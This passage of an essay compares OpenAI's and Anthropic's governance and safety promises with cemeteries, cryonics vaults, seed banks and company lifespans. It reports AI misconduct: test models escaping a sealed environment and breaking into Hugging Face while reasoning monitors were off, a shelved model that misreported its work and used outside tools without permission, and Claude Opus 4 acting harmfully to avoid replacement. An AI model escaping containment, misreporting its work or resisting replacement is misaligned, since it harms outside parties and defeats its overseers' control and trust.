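When the conversion closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Two more directors joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

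Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, overstated the case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the company. In May 2026 Kolter testified in court that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. The dates and reasons are not public, so the delays could have been a few days for paperwork or months for a serious hazard.

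Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labor differently at the same trial. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked about safety research, which the foundation was never meant to do, so he may have meant this more narrowly than it sounds. But the foundation's hiring fits his description. By September it had recruited people to give money away and, as far as the public record shows, nobody to help the committee oversee the company.

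Another difficulty is that the foundation's wealth depends on the company it is supposed to restrain. By then its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion and made up nearly all of its assets. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's share price by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the $1 billion it planned to spend in a year. A cemetery's care fund, by contrast, does not lose value when the cemetery is inspected. CalMatters asked OpenAI in 2025 what safeguards would keep the foundation independent, and got no answer.

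### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026.

On May 18 the nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk announced that he would appeal. The judge doubted he would succeed, because the timing was a question of fact and, in her words, "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

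The dispute over when the harm occurred matters for any promise an organization could abandon slowly. Musk had three years to bring his main claim, for breach of charitable trust, so the harm had to have occurred after August 5, 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company was formed in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. The Daily Journal reports that the judge had twice refused to end the case early because the two sides' timelines conflicted.

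Time limits on lawsuits suit a theft better than mission drift, because a person who sues at the first small step may have no harm to show but may run out of time by waiting until the change is obvious. The limits have a good purpose, since organizations cannot plan if old donors can reopen every decision. The attorneys general are in a stronger position than a donor because they can negotiate before a change takes effect, as they did in 2025.

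### Twenty percent of the computers

Most of OpenAI's promises are too general for anyone to say exactly when it has broken them, but one it made in July 2023 included a number. OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which would try to find out within four years how to ensure that AI far more capable than people does what people intend. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over those four years.

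OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of these people said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

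Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, the company said it had always meant at least 20% for safety work across the whole organization. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which promised the computing power to the superalignment effort and described that effort as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making current models safe. Under the broader definition, testing a chatbot before its release could count toward the total.

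In OpenAI's defense, the team did get substantial resources. It published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI put up $10 million in grants for outside researchers. The team closed before the four years were up, and a company may reasonably spread safety work across departments. But none of this shows that OpenAI delivered the 20%. The announcement set no yearly target and promised no published accounts, so outsiders can only weigh the company's word against that of former staff, some of whom left unhappy.

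Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the promised computing power would have been a smaller share of its total each year. The pledge covered a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has bought far more since. If its total capacity tripled every year, that fifth would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. California's fixed cemetery deposits lost value in the same way, though far more slowly.

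In August 2026 OpenAI said it was increasing the computing power it uses to understand how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is a new commitment and does not account for the old one.

### The summer of 2026 and the shelved model

The announcement followed OpenAI's worst known safety failure. In July the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until about a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made the attack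 public.

Whether anyone told the foundation's safety committee about the earlier warnings is still unknown. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards.

The company then slowed down, at some disadvantage to itself, by stopping certain frontier training for two weeks and holding back larger runs until August 28, when it judged that they met new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time, which made a delay more awkward than usual.

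On September 28 OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

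OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is the best evidence that its safety commitments can change what it does. A company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to release a more capable model and fix it later. But the decision was easy in some respects. Customers do not want a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety one. The wait was also short. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (November 2026) that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come out that month. And according to the published accounts, managers made the decision after their own researchers raised concerns, so it is little evidence of whether the foundation could force such a decision on managers who disagreed.

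OpenAI's written rules leave most safety decisions with management. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the foundation's committee oversees the result. Since April 2025 the policy has also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The company's 2018 charter, still on its website, calls for it to help a careful rival. The two provisions can coexist because they apply to different kinds of rivals, but OpenAI would decide which kind it faced.

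### Capital or control

OpenAI justifies changing its form by arguing that its mission needed more money than a charity could raise. The original nonprofit collected roughly $130 million in donations. As part of the 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). That is about 1,900 times the amount donated. A foundation would also protect very little if it controlled a laboratory nobody used. At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and that restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reports.

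That argument is strong for 2019 but weaker for the December 2024 plan, because investors had already committed well over $20 billion while the nonprofit was in charge and the profit caps still applied. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, did later warn that a $40 billion investment might shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But OpenAI then restructured with the nonprofit still in control, and the foundation's stake rose by about half in under a year. Investors evidently cared more about removing the caps than about removing the foundation.

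Critics answer that control is harder to replace than money. A charity can fund medical research from any source of income, but only a body with control over the company can stop an unsafe release. Not For Private Gain calls oversight of the company the foundation's "most important, most at-risk, and least visible function". It also interprets the mission as requiring OpenAI to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. On that reading, OpenAI would not fail its mission by falling behind a careful competitor, and under the stop-and-assist clause it should then stop competing and help that competitor.

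The disagreement is therefore about whether the mission requires OpenAI to be a leading AI developer. If its rivals are reckless, a weaker OpenAI could leave everyone worse off, and the capital was worth some loss of control. If at least one rival is about as careful as OpenAI, the capital mainly helped OpenAI stay among the leaders. Most of the directors who have to decide which is true sit on the board of the company that would lose by stopping.

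OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner according to press reports, and the sale will test the arrangement again. The foundation's special shares should survive the sale because California requires the foundation's written approval for any change that weakens them. In September the critics were still asking OpenAI to confirm that both the special shares and the safety committee's contractual right of approval would survive.

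## Anthropic's trust, its pause commitment and its stored models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sold shares to the public. It priced them at $83 each on November 18, which raised about $79 billion for the company before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its filings describe what happens to its safety body.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust into their first investment documents the next year. In 2023 the trust received a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure managers check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

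Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. They would therefore lose no money if a delayed release hurt Anthropic's share price, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose billions on paper if the same happened at OpenAI.

In other respects the trust is closer to the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's terms as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. They can request any information that reasonably serves the trust's purpose, but Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential data, or when the burden of answering would far outweigh the benefit.

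The trust exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. The lawyers say that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. An attorney general can go to court over a neglected charity, and two attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, but the lawyers describe no such role for anyone acting on the public's behalf in this trust. If the trustees stopped doing their job, the parties with a clear right to complain would be the company and those stockholders, whose profits the trust is supposed to weigh against the public interest.

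By October 2026, four of the original five trustees had left, leaving only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the other sitting trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

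He has a point, since the first group included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research center, and nobody on the current list has a comparable background. But two of the original five ran global health or development charities, so the trust was never a panel of AI specialists. The turnover is harder to dismiss, because a self-perpetuating board is supposed to provide continuity and this one replaced nearly all its members in about three years.

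### A majority for five weeks

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it met that deadline early. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*, dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

About five weeks later Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong contributor's summary of the company's charter (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

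The missing vote is not known to have changed any decision, and the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by naming someone. But they did not do so for more than four months, while Anthropic was settling the terms of its sale to the public, and the power to appoint a majority has little value when the trust does not use it.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, divides the company's stock into five classes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found the same governance structure in the amended version a week later.

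| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
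| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |

The trust therefore keeps its most important power after the sale. Class T has no expiry date, and public investors cannot outvote it by buying more shares. But almost all of the trust's power lies in choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

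The founders' single Class F share carries no claim on profits. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so any four of the seven can control it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Issuing new stock does not dilute it. A founder can give away 98% of his or her other shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted, and all seven have pledged to give away 80%.

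Their financial interest will remain large even then. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. After giving away 80%, a founder would still have about $4 billion and lose $40 million for every 1% fall in the share price. The trustees don't have this conflict, but they have fewer powers.

### Who can change the trust

In 2023 there were three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also impose a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and made the required supermajority increase as the trust gained power.

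Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the failsafe makes Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's. According to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, their argument rests partly on what happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a self-perpetuating board of independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever shares. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to the brand there. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

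Fried concludes that guardians whom nobody can remove will eventually provoke a reaction that destroys both them and what they guard. If investors can end the trust, the trustees will push the company a little and back off before a crisis. This is plausible, and the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman at OpenAI is consistent with it. But Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had tried such an arrangement. A guardian who always backs off also would not help in the rare emergency for which Anthropic says it created the trust.

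The founders' share has also changed who holds the failsafe. Fried was speaking in June, before Anthropic disclosed the share. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. On Mowshowitz's reading, outside investors cannot remove the trust by themselves, but the founders can with the employees' support.

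That protects the trust from a hostile investor who cares only about quarterly profits. It protects the trust much less if the company's own leaders and staff lose interest in the mission, or come to define it as whatever the company is doing. OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees could do something similar by voting.

### When the founders are gone

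The founders' share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A founder can leave it by resigning from Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another defined cause. If each of the seven had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the probability that at least three remained would be 49% after 20 years and 1% after 50 years. Their actual chances of leaving are connected, since they have already left one AI company together.

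The filing therefore covers several situations that Franklin and the early cryonics societies neglected. When a founder dies, their votes do not pass to an uninterested heir or go up for sale. A deadlock has a defined outcome. When the founders' control ends, a body with its own method of choosing successors is already in place, so no court has to appoint one. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

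According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, the share begins to expire when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg, writing after the filing was public, mentions only founders, so it is unclear whether successors count. If a departing founder can pass the seat to a successor, who can then do the same, the holding company could become a second self-perpetuating board and last as long as Anthropic does.

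The trust would also face a new kind of pressure after the founders' share expired, because public investors, who would have bought their shares partly for profit, would then decide the general votes. The amendment rules in force at that time would determine whether they could abolish the trust. In early October the charter contained no way for other stockholders to override the trust, so the procedure for dismantling it was presumably in the trust's own agreement, which was still unpublished.

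### The promise to pause

The trust decides who governs Anthropic, but it does not require the company to take any particular safety measures. A separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once did. The first version, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic committed that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until its safeguards caught up.

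This promise was unusually clear for an AI developer because it named a condition and a consequence. Anthropic expected that another party's conduct would lead it to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also thought the promise would give its staff a strong reason to work on safety, because they could build the next model only by solving the safety problems.

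A 2024 revision added a wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its main reason was that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if the others carried on. It argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would fall behind the frontier and no longer be able to do useful safety research there. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

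The policy still imposes duties that cost money to meet. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, including its decision on whether to continue development in light of the risks, and shares it with the board and the trust. Independent outsiders review the reports, and readers can check whether one has appeared. But a duty to explain why the company is continuing is much weaker than a duty to stop.

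Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be correct, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already ahead or close behind, and it made the promise anyway. The cost of keeping that promise is what changed. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic paused training, it could keep selling its existing models, but it would still owe the money while its rivals' models improved.

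Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing. He writes that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, the core of the business plan. In the amended filing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

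On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited its abandoned commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter.

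A long list of signatures does not show that a pause would have worked, and signatories who want faster development presumably had reasons other than wanting a pause. The accusation of inconsistency is stronger, because the company's own filing supports it. Anthropic can reply that it is consistent to think that a race is dangerous and that the world is better off with a careful company in it. That reply depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers who would replace it, and the 2023 promise was one of the few things that let outsiders judge in advance whether it would be.

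There is some evidence that Anthropic shows restraint without the promise. It gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at finding security flaws. It has also chosen not to build image and video generators, though it says this is to save computing power for research and safety. Limiting the release of a finished model is easier than not training it, because the company still has the model and can use it internally.

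The commitment to pause lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never announced a pause under it. Anthropic did not need outside approval to remove the commitment. The revision came two months before the trust's appointees first held a majority of the board, so it is weak evidence of how such a majority would treat a similar promise. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now makes its most expensive safety measures depend partly on what its rivals do.

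### Keeping old models

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its models is far cheaper, and it runs for at least the lifetime of the company. Anthropic gave four reasons for it in November 2025. Some users prefer an old model to its replacement. Researchers need old models for comparison. The models might have interests that deserve moral weight, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. The last reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid replacement when it had no other way to object, and Anthropic hoped that a model would be less likely to do this if retirement did not mean deletion.

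The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep the transcript with the weights, but it did not commit to acting on what the model said.

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but did more than it had promised. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of Anthropic's chat service could still choose the model and that software developers could apply for access. In the interview, the model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish weekly essays from it for at least three months. Staff reviewed the essays but did not edit them.

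Anthropic said it was not committing to keep other models available as it has Opus 3. Continued access to Opus 3 is evidence that its weights still exist, because the model could not answer questions without them. For a model that exists only in storage, outsiders have to take the company's word, much as visitors to the Chatsworth vault had to trust that the sealed capsules contained frozen patients.

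The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the promise itself. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines people discovering, months after a model's release, that it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. He argues that keeping the weights would then be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. He also thinks that if developers need a policy to avoid provoking a model, they should not have built it.

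His first objection identifies a real conflict, because every extra copy makes accidental loss less likely and theft more likely. Keeping a copy offline in a guarded building reduces the risk of theft but does not remove it. The promise as written also makes no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to keep, though a government might order Anthropic to destroy such a model, or the company might break its promise. The second objection is weaker as an argument about weights, because models that behave this way in tests already exist, and deleting them would not change that.

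### What storage costs

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 2 terabytes if each number needs two bytes. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so this is an illustration. Three copies need 6 terabytes. Amazon's standard cloud storage has long had a list price of about $23 per terabyte per month, which gives:

6 × $23 × 12 = $1,656 a year

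If the storage price keeps pace with inflation and the endowment earns 3% a year above inflation, the formula from the first section gives a required endowment of $1,656 / 0.03, or about $55,000. The next table shows how this amount changes with the storage price and the return.

| Price per terabyte per month | Yearly cost | Endowment at 3% | Endowment at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (slow archive storage) | $72 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
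| $23 (standard storage) | $1,656 | $55,200 | $165,600 |
| $230 (ten times the standard price) | $16,560 | $552,000 | $1,656,000 |

At the standard price and a 3% return, an endowment for a hundred such models would need $5.5 million. Anthropic took in that much in about 43 minutes during the third quarter of 2026. Checking the copies and moving them to new equipment would probably cost more than the disks. If that work took $50,000 of an engineer's time each year, the endowment would need another $1.7 million. The total of about $7.2 million is trivial for a company of this size, and close to what Alcor's trust held in 2011.

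Running the model would cost far more than storing it. If one AI chip holds 192 gigabytes and rents for $3 an hour, 2 terabytes of weights would need at least eleven chips. Keeping them on all year would cost about $289,000, roughly 175 times as much as storage. Paying for this permanently would take an endowment of $9.6 million per model. This is why Anthropic can promise to store every model but has promised continued access to almost none.

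### If Anthropic ends

The promise requires so little money that a shortage is unlikely to make it fail while Anthropic is in business. The end of the company is a harder case, since the minimum term expires then too and Anthropic named no successor in its commitment.

A merger could end Anthropic as a legal entity while its computers kept running. The buyer might keep the old weights out of habit for a few years, until an employee looking for savings found files nobody had opened in a decade. Deleting them would save very little, but it would take only one decision and nobody outside would know. In a bankruptcy, by contrast, creditors would want to sell the recent models. A buyer might pay billions for them and have no interest in the safeguards Anthropic had kept around them.

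Three copies do not help much with either problem, because they share every risk that comes from their owner. One manager can order the deletion of all three, and one unpaid bill can close the accounts that hold them. If Anthropic encrypts the copies to prevent theft, losing the keys would make all three unreadable. ICARDA's seeds survived partly because a separate institution held the duplicates, but storing Claude's weights at a separate institution would give thieves another target.

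### If the software is lost

The weights are only a long list of numbers. To use them, an engineer also needs a description of how the parts of the model fit together, the tokenizer (the table that turns text into the numbers the model takes in), and a program that carries out the calculations. That program usually depends on other software written for a particular kind of chip. Chips and software libraries change every few years, so the file could become unusable long before it decayed.

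In *Century-Scale Storage* (2024), an essay for the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard's law school, the writer Maxwell Neely-Cohen asked how someone starting today could keep digital material for a hundred years. He compared hard drives, cloud services, tape and other methods, none of which can be left unattended. Drives fail, storage companies close or change their terms, and old tapes need machines that manufacturers have stopped making. He concluded that long-term storage depends above all on maintenance by people and institutions that continue to care about the material.

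Storing files for a century on drives that last five years would take about twenty rounds of copying. A custodian can automate much of the copying and detect errors by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file before and after. The software also needs to be kept usable. One method is to preserve the original programs and write an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one. Another is to keep a full written description of the model, from which future engineers could write a new program.

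The second method is more promising for AI models than for most old software, because a model's calculations mostly multiply and add tables of numbers, and the instructions are short compared with the weights. Engineers could test the restored model by giving it a set of saved questions and comparing its answers with the originals. Small differences in how chips round numbers might change some answers, so the custodian would also have to save the model's internal calculations for a few of the questions. The instructions and test material would fit on an ordinary laptop, but somebody has to record them while people who understand the model still work at the company. Anthropic's commitment covers the weights, the interview and a report on the model's development and use, but does not mention the software needed to run the model.

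## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Its last column shows how long each case ran before something went wrong, or how long it has run so far if nothing has.

| Case | What the custodian kept | Who paid, and when | Who could check | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth vault | Nine frozen people | Relatives, mostly in installments | Nobody, without cutting open a capsule | All nine thawed | 9 years |
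| New Jersey vault | Two frozen people | One husband, as bills came in | The husband, by opening the lid | Bad handling of a faulty capsule; both thawed | About 9 years |
| James Bedford | One frozen body | Bedford, his family, then an Alcor director | His family, later Alcor | Still frozen | 59 years |
| Alcor | About 200 frozen people | Each patient, in a lump sum at death | A separate trust | Still operating | 54 years |
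| Michigan cemeteries | Graves and prepaid funerals | Customers, in advance | A bank and a state regulator | New owner took up to $70 million | 6 days after the sale |
| California cemeteries | Graves | Buyers, one deposit each | A state regulator | 159 of 180 funds too small | 78 years after the first minimum deposit |
| Aleppo gene bank | 141,052 seed samples | Donors, year by year | Its own staff and outside experts | Site lost, but 83% already copied to Svalbard | 7 years after the first copies |
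| West Valley | Nuclear waste | The plant's operator, through fees | State and federal regulators | Fund far too small; taxpayers stepped in | 10 years after opening |
| English chantries | Masses for the dead | Founders, in land | The Church | Parliament closed them | Up to about 360 years |
| Franklin's Boston trust | Loans to young craftsmen | Franklin, at death | City officials and courts | Loans stopped, but the money lasted | 95 years for the loans, 200 for the money |
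| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | Donors, then investors | Two attorneys general | Nonprofit kept control; profit caps went | 10 years |
| Anthropic's pause promise | A limit on training unsafe models | Anthropic, if it ever paused | Anyone who read the policy | Anthropic dropped it | 29 months |
| Anthropic's stored models | Model weights | Anthropic, year by year | Nobody outside, for most models | No known loss | 1 year |

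### Funding

Collecting the money at the start did not always secure long-term care, though it looks like the clearest difference between the cryonics organizations that collapsed and the ones that lasted. Russ Stanley paid in advance and still thawed at Chatsworth beside people who had paid almost nothing. Michigan's cemetery customers also paid in advance, and the cemeteries' owner took their money despite a law protecting it from the owner. California's cemeteries reported making every deposit the law required, but most of their funds were still too small.

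A large fund has not always been necessary either. Bedford's money ran out long ago, and ICARDA, which ran the Aleppo gene bank, depended on donors. Bedford's body and ICARDA's seed collection both survived because somebody else paid when it mattered. The New Jersey vault failed even though its owner could afford the nitrogen, because he made mistakes with the capsule.

The cases better fit a narrower rule, that money is safer when the custodian cannot spend it alone. Alcor's trust reviews each bill before paying, and an insurance company held most of Boston's Franklin money for about a century. In Michigan, a bank held the trust funds but sent the money wherever the new owner asked, so in practice he could spend it alone. The rule does not help when a fund was too small from the start, as at West Valley.

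### Mission drift

In two of the cases, an exact purpose did not prevent drift. Franklin set exact terms for his loans, and the lending died out anyway, partly because so few young men could meet the terms. Anthropic's promise to pause was the most exact of the AI promises, and it lasted 29 months.

Exact wording made the change to Anthropic's policy easier to see, because critics could point to a commitment that was in one version and missing from the next. Franklin's loans in Boston, by contrast, dwindled over decades without any single decision that anyone could have challenged.

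How hard a promise is to keep seems to matter more than how it is worded. Anthropic has kept its promise to store old models, which is cheap, and dropped its promise to pause, which is expensive. Two cases don't fit this pattern. Staff at the Leningrad seed bank kept their promise even though some of them died as a result. The Crown closed the chantries, which cost it nothing, because their land was worth taking. So what a custodian or a government stands to gain by ending a promise can matter as much as how hard the promise is to keep.

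### Succession

Most of the things that survived for a long time did so through a change of custody. Bedford's body went through four arrangements before it reached Alcor. Franklin's Boston fund outlived the town officers he had put in charge, and ICARDA rebuilt its collection in two other countries. Before the West Valley plant opened, New York State had agreed to take over its waste. California's Lincoln Memorial Park had a care fund but nobody to take over from its owner, and the graves deteriorated.

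The Michigan case shows that a successor can also endanger what it takes over. The cemeteries had a willing buyer and a regulator's approval, but the thefts began with the handover.

Families are not obviously worse custodians than organizations. Bedford's wife and son kept him frozen for fifteen years, while all three of the first American cryonics organizations shut down. Nicholas DeBlasio was just as devoted but failed to preserve his wife's body in New Jersey. The Bedfords used outside companies for much of that time and eventually transferred his care to Alcor, whereas DeBlasio carried on alone.

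The cases also differ in how long a lapse can last before the damage is permanent. Franklin's money survived a gap in succession that would have been fatal to a frozen patient. This probably explains more of the contrast between his fund and the early cryonics societies than the quality of the people in charge does. Model weights resemble both, because they can sit untouched for years but a single deletion is permanent.

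### How often companies disappear

A dozen cases are too few to establish a failure rate, so it helps to compare them with larger datasets. Daepp and colleagues put the half-life of a publicly traded North American company at about ten years. They measure a company's lifespan from its first sales report in a financial database, which may come long after its founding, to its last.

A century contains ten such half-lives, so the chance of lasting that long is:

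(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

Daepp and colleagues put a company's chance of surviving a century at only 0.0045%, because they round the death rate up to 0.1 a year, which corresponds to a half-life of about seven years. A half-life of ten years would make the chance about twenty times higher.

The definition of death matters even more for a custodian, because nearly half of the deaths were mergers or acquisitions and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. The next table keeps the ten-year half-life but changes which disappearances count as deaths.

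| What counts as an ending | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|
| Any disappearance from the database | 0.1% |
| Any disappearance except a merger or acquisition | 2% |
| Only bankruptcy or liquidation | 57% |

The last row is far too hopeful because it assumes that every buyer keeps every promise it inherits. StoneMor did put money back into the Indiana cemetery trusts, but Clayton Smart was also a buyer. The true figure for a promise lies within this wide range, and we cannot narrow it using company data without a record of what buyers did with the duties they took on.

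Other studies of companies give different results. *The Longevity of the Japanese Big Businesses* (Shimizu, 2002) examined 1,273 firms listed in the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange and concluded that their average life may exceed a century. If a firm's yearly risk of failure is constant, an average life of 100 years means that risk is 1% and the chance of lasting a century is 37%. These firms were already large and successful, which may explain part of the difference.

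*On the Mortality of Companies* (Richmond and Roehner, 2022) disputes the constant rate. It finds that a company's risk of dying falls for its first 20 to 30 years and then rises, as it does for people. Data from groups of more than 500,000 American start-ups support the fall well. The evidence for the rise is poor because it comes from 53 companies that had dropped out of an index of large British firms, all of them dead by the paper's definition, which counts takeovers as deaths. In a sample with no survivors, the death rate has to climb steeply at the oldest ages. The paper's trend also implies that no company can live past 283 years, although hundreds already have.

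### How often international organizations die

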